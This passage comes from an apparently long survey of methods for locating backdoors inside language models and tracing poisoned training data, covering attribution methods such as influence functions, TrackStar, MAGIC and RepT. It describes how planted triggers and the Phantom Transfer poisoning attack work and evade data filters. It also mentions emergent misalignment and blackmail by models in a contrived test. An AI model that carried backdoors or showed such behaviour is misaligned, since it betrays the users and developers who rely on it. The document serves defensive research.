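Only two of the six backdoors fell by 90%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeats the fixed-refusal experiment and finds an even weaker effect. With 32 attention heads turned off, Llama 2 gave the exact planted sentence on about 65% of triggered prompts, but still refused in some wording on about 99%. Both models also got worse on ordinary prompts and began refusing some harmless requests. For this behaviour at least, the heads that Yu and colleagues' method finds are not used only by the backdoor.

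Other studies locate the most important components elsewhere. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the selective attention of a single head in a critical layer cut attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger, which is a much more concentrated effect than any in the table. An early study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that MLPs in the early layers mattered most, together with the step that turns tokens into numbers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studied a poisoned adapter, found that MLPs in the middle and later layers mattered most. Its initial evidence pointed to one matrix inside the MLPs, but its patching experiment ruled that matrix out as the main pathway. These studies used different models, triggers and behaviours, so their findings may all be correct for the backdoors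 they examined, but they don't give a defender a standard place to look.

In most of this work, researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Researchers in France instead planted theirs during pretraining, when they built Gaperon, a family of French and English models. They deliberately included harmless triggers that switch English text to French or German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared these triggers with fake ones of the same length in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They listed the ten attention heads most important for each trigger and the ten most important for writing ordinary French or German. Three to six heads were on both lists, far more than chance would produce. Switching off the shared heads in the 8-billion-weight model made it worse at predicting German text, both with the trigger and without.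 The backdoor seems to work mostly by turning on a language ability the model already had, so removing those heads would damage that ability too.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model layer by layer. Attention heads in early layers gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a classifier trained to recognise French mostly labels as English. In the last layer, a single MLP turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

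The same backdoor looks spread out or concentrated depending on the layer. Corrupting the last position in the prompt at any layer stops the switch to French, so that position is a bottleneck. But it is not a set of weights that someone could delete. The model uses the last position of every prompt to choose the next word, and corrupting it can produce nonsense.

Antoun and colleagues looked for something more selective in the same family. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a layer's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Switching off certain features in the residual stream in the middle of the 8-billion-weight model reduced the French trigger's success from 82% to 3%. One feature in the attention output identified triggered prompts perfectly, yet switching off the suspect features there had no effect. A component can therefore be a reliable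 sign of the trigger without being necessary for the behaviour. The search also relied on knowing the trigger. Autoencoders trained on text without it still found features that control the output language, but tracing the route from trigger to behaviour required comparisons with triggered prompts.

All of these experiments intervene on a model's activity while it processes a prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component can be important in such experiments even if its own weights don't implement the behaviour, because it may only pass on a signal from earlier layers. The MLP in Gaperon's last layer may be an example, since it also turns ordinary French signals into French words. The weights that poisoning changed most could therefore be in the early layers that recognise the trigger, where the effect is spread thinly over many heads.

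## Influence functions and what they can say about causes

Finding the heads and layers that carry a backdoor doesn't identify the documents that caused it. To identify them, a developer needs to know how the model would differ if it had trained on everything except a given document. Retraining without the document would answer this counterfactual question directly, but retraining once per document is infeasible for a dataset of millions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a faster method from statistics into machine learning. An influence function estimates the answer from the trained model alone, by calculating how its weights would shift if the document counted slightly less in training.

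### The formula

Training looks for weights that make the average loss over all *n* examples as low as possible, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. Each example supplies 1/*n* of that average. The influence function computes the effect of reducing one example's share by a tiny amount, then scales the result up to a full removal:

score of example = (1/*n*) × (gradient of the query's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss)

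The query is the behaviour under investigation, such as the planted answer to a prompt containing the trigger. A training example's score predicts how much higher the query's loss would be if the model had trained without that example. A large positive score therefore means the example supported the behaviour.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss gives the direction in which removing the example would push the weights. How far they move depends on the other examples, which H, the Hessian, accounts for. It is a table with a row and a column for every weight, and its entries describe how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. If moving in some direction would greatly raise the loss on other examples, the weights barely move that way. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. Multiplying the gradient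 by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the resulting change in the weights. The gradient of the query's loss then converts that into a change in the model's behaviour.

### A model that learns a mean

The smallest useful example is a model with one weight, θ, that predicts θ for every input. If the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the data. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, training ends at θ = 4.

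The gradient of the loss on the last point is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6. The loss has constant curvature, H = 1. Removing the 10 should therefore move θ by ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. The actual mean of the remaining points, 1, 2 and 3, is 2. The formula underestimates the change because it extrapolates from a tiny reduction in the point's weight, which leaves almost four points in the average, while full removal leaves only three. With a million points this error would be negligible.

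Suppose the behaviour under investigation is the answer 10. Its loss at θ = 4 is 18 and its gradient is −6, so the example's score is ¼ × (−6) × 1 × (−6) = 9. The formula predicts that the loss would rise from 18 to 27, but at the true mean of 2 it would be 32.

Now suppose that someone planted the 10 twice, so that the data are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, and the mean is 5.2.

| Points removed | Mean predicted by the formula | True mean | True fall |
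|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 | 4.24 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Both 10s | 3.28 | 2 | 3.2 |

Removing both 10s has more than twice the effect of removing one, as with the two planted passages about the bridge. Adding up the single-example effects therefore understates their combined effect, even if each one were measured by retraining.

### Why repeated poison can score near zero

In a simple mean, the understatement grows with the poison's share of the data. If a share *s* of the points are identical poison, the formula's scores add up to (1 − *s*) times the true effect. With a share as small as that of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, the sum for a mean would be almost exactly right.

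For a backdoor, however, the scores of the poisoned documents can add up to zero even though together they caused all of the planted behaviour. In the two-weight model of the previous section, only poisoned documents affected w₂, the weight for the trigger. Once training had settled, the model fitted every document exactly, so the gradient of the loss on each poisoned document was zero, and the formula gives each of them a score of zero. Each score is correct for the removal of a single document, because if one of a hundred poisoned documents had been missing, the other ninety-nine would have led to the same weights. But if all hundred had been missing, w₂ would never have moved from its starting value and there would be no backdoor.

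Real networks rarely fit their training data exactly, so poisoned documents get small influence scores instead of zeros. But the documents are still redundant. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 500 documents and also with 250, so removing any half of the 500 would probably have left a working backdoor.

This makes it harder to predict what removal would achieve than to search for suspect documents. An investigator can still use scores that are uniformly too small, as long as the poisoned documents rank above the clean ones. The next section covers experiments with planted poison that test whether they do.

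### The assumptions that large networks break

Koh and Liang derived the formula by assuming that the loss surface is shaped like a bowl, with a single minimum, and that training reaches it. Simple models meet these conditions. In one test, they trained a model with 127 inputs to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed all but four of the children from its 20,000 training examples. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the trained model misjudged many children in the test set. For one such error, the formula gave the four children scores 30 to 40 times as high as those of the next most influential patients.

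Developers stop training a large network before its loss reaches a minimum, and in some directions its loss surface is flat or curves downwards. H then has no usable inverse. The standard fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. This in effect penalises movement away from the current weights, so the formula no longer predicts where retraining without that penalty would end up.

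Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much these departures matter. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, removed one random example at a time, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual change. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean the formula ranked the removals perfectly.

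| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | Modified question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The formula did no better than chance at predicting the effect of retraining from scratch. The last column compares it with the effect of removing the example while keeping the weights, and the predictions on the rest of the data, close to those of the trained model. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate this second effect well, and that it is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is a poor substitute for retraining when the goal is exact removal, because it describes a small adjustment to a model that has seen the poison.

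Koh and Liang had reported a much better match for a small image network, a correlation of 0.86 with retraining. That network had only 2,616 weights, the test covered the 100 most influential examples, and they started retraining from the trained weights. Bae and colleagues' test was also harder because a random example usually has so little effect that other differences between two training runs can obscure it.

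Chance differences between runs set a limit on every method. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the average squared error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts:

error = (prediction − average over runs)² + variance between runs

A better influence method can reduce its own estimation error, but not the variation between training runs. If two runs on identical data differ by more than the effect of removing a document, no score for that document can predict what a particular new run will do.

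The remaining assumption is that the effects of individual training examples add up. Koh and Liang left the influence of groups of examples as an open question. Bae and colleagues found that the error from linear extrapolation rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

### Approximating the Hessian

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert, so every practical method replaces H with something smaller. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three replacements.

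Gradient similarity drops H. It scores a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's, which amounts to assuming that the loss on the other examples curves equally in every direction.

TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimates the resistance from the gradients themselves. For each passage it computes

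G = R^(−½) · P · (gradient / √V)

and then scales G to length one. The score is the dot product of the passage's G with the query's. V holds the typical squared size of each weight's gradient, so dividing by √V stops a few weights with huge gradients from dominating. P is a random matrix that compresses billions of numbers into 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products. R records which compressed components tend to be large together across many examples, and multiplying by R^(−½) plays them down. Chang and colleagues build R partly from the queries, because otherwise the top results mostly imitated the wording of the question template.

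K-FAC stays closest to the original formula. It ignores interactions between layers, and within a layer it treats the incoming signals and the outgoing gradients as statistically independent. Two small matrices can then represent the layer's curvature. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, they hold about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. EK-FAC, a refinement, corrects some of the resulting error with one more pass over the data.

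### The cost of a pass over the training set

All three methods need a gradient for every training example they score. Computing each gradient means running the model forwards and backwards over the text, which is also most of the computation in training on it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for one query takes about as much compute as pretraining itself. They could handle about 80 queries in one pass over the data before running out of memory.

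TrackStar saves the compressed gradients so that later queries take less computation. Chang and colleagues did this for an 8-billion-weight model and its entire training set of 160 billion tokens, divided into 365 million passages. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients for every passage would fill about 48 terabytes. A developer who had saved them could run a query for a newly discovered backdoor with little further computation, but the gradients are specific to one set of weights and would be out of date after further training.

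In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) report that gradient similarity took 23 minutes to score 10,000 examples with a model of 1 billion weights. At the same rate and on the same hardware, 365 million examples would take about 19 months. They instead train a small text encoder to imitate the gradient scores. The encoder scored the same 10,000 examples in about two minutes, after four minutes of preparation. However, this method also leaves out the Hessian, and its accuracy falls considerably on kinds of text it did not train on. That is a serious drawback in a search for poison, which may be unlike anything the investigator has prepared for.

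### Checking the scores against models trained without the data

High scores are useful to an investigator only if they go to examples that taught the model the behaviour. To test whether they do, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and filtered every sentence with that property out of the training set. They trained one model on the full set and another on the filtered set. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had plausibly taught the first model those answers.

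The models used the GPT-2 design and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, mostly from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. Each test question was a pair of sentences that differed only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues scored about 5 million training sentences against both sentences in each pair. They subtracted each training sentence's score for the wrong sentence from its score for the right one, then counted how many of the ten with the largest difference had the property. They compared this with BM25, a standard keyword search that uses only the text, not the model.

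| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Top ten with the property (best method) | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "Not playing anymore", not "playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
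| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, trained on Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

The accuracies are for the largest models. The accuracies for facts cover only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training data, and a model had to give the right answer in three different wordings. Filtering made so little difference to these facts that only 52 from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia qualified for the test.

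Keyword search did best on "himself" because the test depends on that one word, and any sentence containing it has a good chance of showing the pattern. A backdoor triggered by a fixed string is a similar case. Keyword search did worse on facts, partly because of the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search returned sentences about France in general. It improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

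Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it also teaches a model to match a pronoun to a boy. For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these sentences may really have contributed, as the harmless number lists did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Others, such as the fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23.", seem to have ranked high as a side effect of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

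So the percentages measure how much innocent text an investigator would delete by trusting the list, which for most of these properties would be half or more of the top ten. They don't directly measure how often the method was wrong about causes. The test also gave the methods a matched pair of right and wrong outputs, which an investigator may not have. With the right sentence alone, the rankings for "himself" and "anymore" were no longer good enough.

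A top-ten list also doesn't show how many of the relevant examples a longer list would contain. An investigator might not need to find them all. Since 100 documents were too few for Souly and colleagues' attack, finding 150 of the 250 and retraining without them could have been enough to stop it.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Rankings agreed moderately between methods of the same type, such as two based on gradients, but little between methods of different types. Two investigators with the same model and data could therefore suspect quite different training examples.

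### Larger models

Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, each with one random start. Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to much larger ones, versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion weights. They asked 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents for each question.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 highest-ranked documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when the 5 million documents contained it. The top documents often demonstrated a method instead, such as code that calculates the slope of a line. Documents that influenced the model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to the others, and each had less effect than the top documents for a factual question.

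This suggests that some backdoors would be easier to trace than others. A planted false statement is like a fact, so a few documents may stand out as influential. A behaviour that relies on a general ability, such as writing insecure code, could draw on a great many documents, most of them harmless. Ruis and colleagues did not study backdoors, so this is an extrapolation.

Searching only a sample of the training data saves computation but risks missing the poison. Their sample of 5 million documents contained 2.5 billion tokens. A sample of that size from the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model would contain only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents on average, and sometimes none.

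Scoring the full dataset avoids that problem but makes the ranking harder. Chang and colleagues tested an earlier gradient method, TRAK, on finding sentences that state a given fact. When each question came with 300 distractors, TRAK scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means a correct sentence always ranks first. When the search covered all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. TrackStar did much better, but BM25 still beat it at finding text that states the fact.

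TrackStar was better than keyword search at finding text that changes the model's output. Chang and colleagues tested this by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measuring how much more probable the answer became. Many of the passages that raised this probability most did not contain the fact. Some only gave the model another example of a name or a type of answer. Keyword search and influence functions therefore find partly different passages, and a developer looking for the cause of a behaviour has reason to use both. However, the one-step test measures the effect of adding a passage, which can be very different from the effect of leaving one out when the poison is redundant.

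### Following the training run backwards

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC avoids approximating the Hessian. It works backward through the actual training run to compute how each example's share in the training affected the final model. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights. It then loads the saved state from one step earlier, along with the batch used there, and computes how much each example in the batch affected the query's loss through that update. Next, it calculates how the query's loss depends on the earlier state, and it repeats this process until it reaches the start of training. An example's score is the sum of its contributions.

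This calculation avoids two of the broken assumptions. It follows the weights that training actually produced, so training need not end at a minimum. It also keeps the random start and data order fixed, and estimates how this particular run would have gone with different examples.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random sets of examples, retraining with everything else unchanged, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. When they removed 1% of the data, the correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for older methods. For an adapter trained on top of Google's Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing. These results are strong evidence that the poor results in Bae and colleagues' table come from the approximations and from randomness, and that the effect of training data on a given run is predictable in principle.

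However, the scores are still slopes. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, even an exact slope predicts that removing 10 would leave a mean of 2.5, when the true mean would be 2. MAGIC's accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, chosen at random. Poisoned examples all change the model in the same direction, so a linear prediction could fail for a small set of them even if it works for random sets of the same size.

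MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a slight change in how much an example counts in training changes the result only slightly. Many standard training routines aren't smooth in this sense. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then poisoned examples used in those early steps get no score.

Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute needed for many queries by running the backward calculation on a few well-chosen combinations of them. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights. Someone tracing a single backdoor may not need this method, because the average loss over many triggered prompts can serve as one query. One backward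 run still takes more compute than retraining once without a suspected source. It is worth doing only if the developer has no suspected source, since it scores every example at once.

Pretraining adds a numerical obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 86 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tried to trace its arithmetic ability back through all 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, a factor of more than 10⁵² over the whole run, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but they correlated with the results of retraining at only about 0.2, which is not clearly better than chance.

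The method worked over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million weights and windows of 100 steps, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. A developer with saved checkpoints could examine one window at a time, but would have to know roughly when the model was trained on the poison. If the poison was spread throughout pretraining, each window would contain only a little of it.

Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random start, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking of the same blocks of text was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations of at most 0.09. But patterns across whole categories of text were stable. Worked arithmetic examples, for instance, were always overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

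On average, though, the worked examples scored close to zero. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues removed all of them from a later part of training. The resulting model solved none of 200 test problems, while models trained with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed instead solved 148 on average. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably made removing them more harmful. Still, someone who judged the category by its average score would have concluded that removing it would do little harm.

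## Searching for planted poison in the training set

A developer may search for poison for three reasons. The first is to find which training examples led to a bad output, and a few poisoned documents near the top of a ranking may be enough to confirm an attack. The second is to check for a suspected attack, perhaps because a contractor supplied the data. In that case there is no output to trace, so the developer must look for something odd in the data itself. The third is to retrain without the poison, which is hardest because the developer needs to find nearly all of it.

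### Why removal needs a nearly complete list

Most tests of attribution methods report precision, which measures how much of the top of the list is poison. Removal depends on recall, which measures how much of the poison is on the list:

precision at *k* = poisoned examples in the top *k* / *k*

recall at *k* = poisoned examples in the top *k* / all poisoned examples

Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents, and the 100 documents ranked highest by a search are all poisoned. The search has 100% precision but only 10% recall. Retraining without those 100 leaves 900 poisoned documents in place, far more than the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues' attack.

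A developer only has to remove enough poisoned documents to stop the attack from working, but they don't know how many the training set contains or how many the attack requires. Deleting clean documents by mistake matters less than missing poisoned ones, because the developer only loses some training data.

Even a short list of suspect documents can lead to a complete one if those at the top share a strange phrase, because the developer can then search the training set for that phrase.

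### Tracing a bad output

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, report the best results on planted poison. Their method, RepT, drops the gradients on the weights and works with the activity inside one layer. For each example it records the layer's activity at the last token of the prompt, then the gradient of the loss with respect to that activity at the first token of the response. The first part summarises the prompt, and the second gives the direction in which the activity would have to change to start that response. Joined together, they form the example's signature:

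score = cosine similarity (signature of training example, signature of bad output)

RepT was tested on adapters for three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The fine-tuning data mixed ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public set of prompts and answers, with a much smaller number of poisoned examples. The poison was harmful answers in one test and, in another, a backdoor that worked on more than 99% of triggered prompts. On the backdoor, several competing methods had a precision of about 5% at almost every list length, the same as random picking if one example in twenty were poisoned. At that rate, the set would have held at least 5,000 examples, because RepT found about 250 poisoned ones. The table gives precision for Llama 2 7B.

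| Method | Harmful answers, top 10 | Harmful answers, top 250 | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.1% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| LESS, a gradient method for adapters | 90.4% | 24.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 98.8% | 100% | 99.8% |

A method's top ten results can be misleading. Nine of the ten examples that LESS ranked highest were harmful, but only about 60 of its top 250 were. RepT's result means that the training set contained at least 247 harmful examples, so deleting LESS's top 250 would have left at least three-quarters of them in place.

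RepT's reported results are close to perfect, though the test probably suited it. If the poisoned prompts share a trigger and the planted responses begin alike, their signatures will be nearly identical. The six competing methods all relied on gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether a keyword search would have done as well.

Bad output is harder to trace to the training examples that caused it when it looks nothing like them. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, sometimes start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could trace those answers back to the insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well each example's gradient aligned with the gradients of the harmful answers. They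 then calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion weights and 0.604 for a Qwen model. The link is detectable in both, but in the Qwen model it is too weak to sort individual examples. The models had trained only on the insecure examples, so this was not quite a search through a training set. Half of the examples in the test were also bad, a far higher share than most attackers could manage.

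In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) ran a small-scale search of text from a pretraining corpus. They inserted a pair of words at 1,024 places in the text and fine-tuned a model with about 200 million weights on it, so that the first word would prompt the second. They then searched a mixture of 100 poisoned documents and 12,800 clean ones. Poisoned documents made up 0.78% of the mixture (the paper's figure of 0.078% seems to be a misplaced decimal point), so 100 random picks would include fewer than one on average.

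In Mack and colleagues' model, a bottleneck before each MLP lets through only a few features from a very large fixed list. A developer can index documents by those features, much as a search engine indexes pages by their words, without training a separate sparse autoencoder. Queries containing the trigger brought up more poisoned documents than random queries did, and the built-in features worked about as well as those from an autoencoder. But with every method, only a small share of the top 100 results were poisoned. Mack and colleagues also estimate that at 1.3 billion weights, such a model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary one of similar ability.

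### Searching on suspicion

Even without a bad output to trace, a developer can catch crude poison by reading the data or having a language model read it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on such poison before turning to their own, subtler attack. One filter compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and the other had a language model judge each example. Both caught every example of a backdoor triggered by a nonsense word, though the judge wrongly flagged 6% of clean examples. When given a description of the attack, both also caught every poisoned example in a set meant to give a model Hitler's persona. The word-frequency filter missed every poisoned example in another set, built around Israeli dishes, but the judge caught them all when given a description of the attack.

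Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two attacks that hide information in the wording of harmless multiple-choice answers. Given a description of the attack and its code, the judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. Hidden poison can therefore be easy to find if someone knows how it was hidden.

A developer may instead suspect a general trait, such as malice or flattery. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, search for a trait by using the direction in a layer's activity that corresponds to it. Their main method is an influence function that replaces the bad output's loss with the activity along that direction. The cheapest version skips gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the direction:

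score = trait direction · layer's activity on the example

This took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function. The methods were tested on four fine-tuning sets, covering bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions and faulty mathematics. Half the examples in each set were bad, so picking at random would have been right half the time.

Reddy and colleagues ran the largest search of this kind, on all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, an open post-training dataset with no planted poison. They were looking for ordinary examples that happen to weaken a model's safety training, so they ranked all the examples by how well their gradients matched those of known unsafe responses. They used a simplified version of their gradient method, limited to the last four blocks of the network, which scored the whole dataset in about an hour on eight H100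 processors. The top of the ranking included failed tool calls and arithmetic told as a story, which few people would pick out as dangerous by reading them.

### Poison that reads like ordinary text

Draganov and colleagues designed the Phantom Transfer attack to get past filters even when the filters were given a full description of it. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer Alpaca's 52,000 prompts as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns connected with the target, and every answer in which a judging model detected even slight sympathy for it. The remaining answers look like training data for a terse assistant. When asked to explain what an API is, the teacher for the UK set answered, "A software intermediary."

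Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference, even when a different company had made the teacher. Draganov and colleagues measured this by asking each model 50 variants of a question about its favourite thing of a given kind. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named it after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3. The informed judge was told the target, the method and which model was the teacher.

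| Target | Share the informed judge removed | Named target, 10% removed at random | Named target, after the judge | Named target, after rewording every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Every example in these sets was poisoned, so the judge missed at least 94% of the poison. The uninformed filters did no better, and they flagged about as many examples in a clean dataset, so their flags were almost useless for detecting poison. Four methods that look for unusual clusters or outliers also failed.

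The filter with the biggest advantage was a classifier, because it was trained on labelled poison from the same four attacks. It sorted examples into five classes, one for clean data and one for each target, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it reduced GPT-4.1 mini's preference for Stalin to zero but left its preferences for the other three targets at 34% to 56%.

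Rewording had a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call it marginal. It cut the Stalin preference in GPT-4.1 by three-quarters and the Reagan preference in GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%. But it was unreliable, since GPT-4.1 mini named the United Kingdom more often after the same treatment.

Phantom Transfer requires much more control over the training data than the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The two-weight model would roughly predict this for an attack without a trigger, because the clean and poisoned examples then pull the same weights in opposite directions. A version with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan bring out a preference for Catholicism, used 25,000 poisoned examples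 and 25,000 clean ones, and neither the informed judge nor rewording stopped it.

When a whole dataset is poisoned, the developer can easily remove all the poison by discarding the dataset. But the filters could not identify the dataset as one to discard, or separate out the examples worth keeping.

In November 2026, *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, used Phantom Transfer's poisoned and clean datasets to test attribution methods. It reports that one method, GradDiff, identifies the planted trait by comparing gradients, without anyone specifying a trait in advance. The filters had failed even when the trait was specified, so gradients seem to carry a signal that isn't visible to someone reading the text. For comparison, the researchers had a clean dataset from the same kind of teacher, which someone who has bought or downloaded data would rarely have.

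Naming the trait tells a developer what to test the model for, and a failed test gives them a bad output to trace. The name alone doesn't tell them which documents to delete, but a search may not be able to find more than the trait when each document contributes only a little. Judging examples one at a time can also mislead. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can bring out a backdoor that the poison alone doesn't create.

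### Deleting what the search finds

A ranking is useful for removal only if a model retrained without the top examples behaves differently. When Kowal and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained, a language model rated the new model as substantially less malicious or sycophantic for all four datasets. Reddy and colleagues removed the top 20% of Tulu 3 and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This lowered the success rate of GCG by up to 22%. GCG is an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Removing examples that a language model had judged unsafe helped less.

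Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got much weaker results from deletion. They used EK-FAC, the refined approximation to the Hessian, to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They took 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking and deleted them, counted them twice, or rewrote only their responses. They then retrained each of four models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, from its original starting point with the data in the same order. Deleting or double-counting the examples had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting them had large effects in the intended direction.

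They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a standard safety test on which safer models score higher. The unmodified model scored 84.1%. The influential examples here are those that supposedly supported refusal.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5% | 80.6% |
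| Counted twice | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Responses rewritten to refuse | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Responses rewritten to comply | 41.6% | 63.1% |

Deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked as teaching refusal weakened the behaviour less than deleting random ones, but rewriting them to comply weakened it far more than rewriting random ones. EK-FAC had identified examples that could change the behaviour if rewritten, but the behaviour didn't depend on them.

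Refusing and admitting ignorance are broad habits supported by many examples, so a model can still learn them from the remaining 97.5% of the data. It learns a planted backdoor only from the poisoned examples, so if a developer deletes enough of them, it won't learn to react to the trigger. But if too many remain, the model can still learn the backdoor, and a developer who deletes the top-ranked 2.5%, retrains and sees no change could wrongly conclude that they had suspected the wrong examples.

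Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* similarly reports that filtering fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly against traits that nobody had planted. The traits it examined in Gemini models included negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test.

The difference between deleting and rewriting poisoned documents fits the two-weight model, where documents that contained the trigger but continued normally quickly weakened the backdoor. Rewriting a poisoned document's response turns it into such a document. A developer who has found only part of the poison might therefore do better to correct the examples they found than to delete them, though Luo and colleagues did not test this on backdoors.

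### Searching at the scale of pretraining

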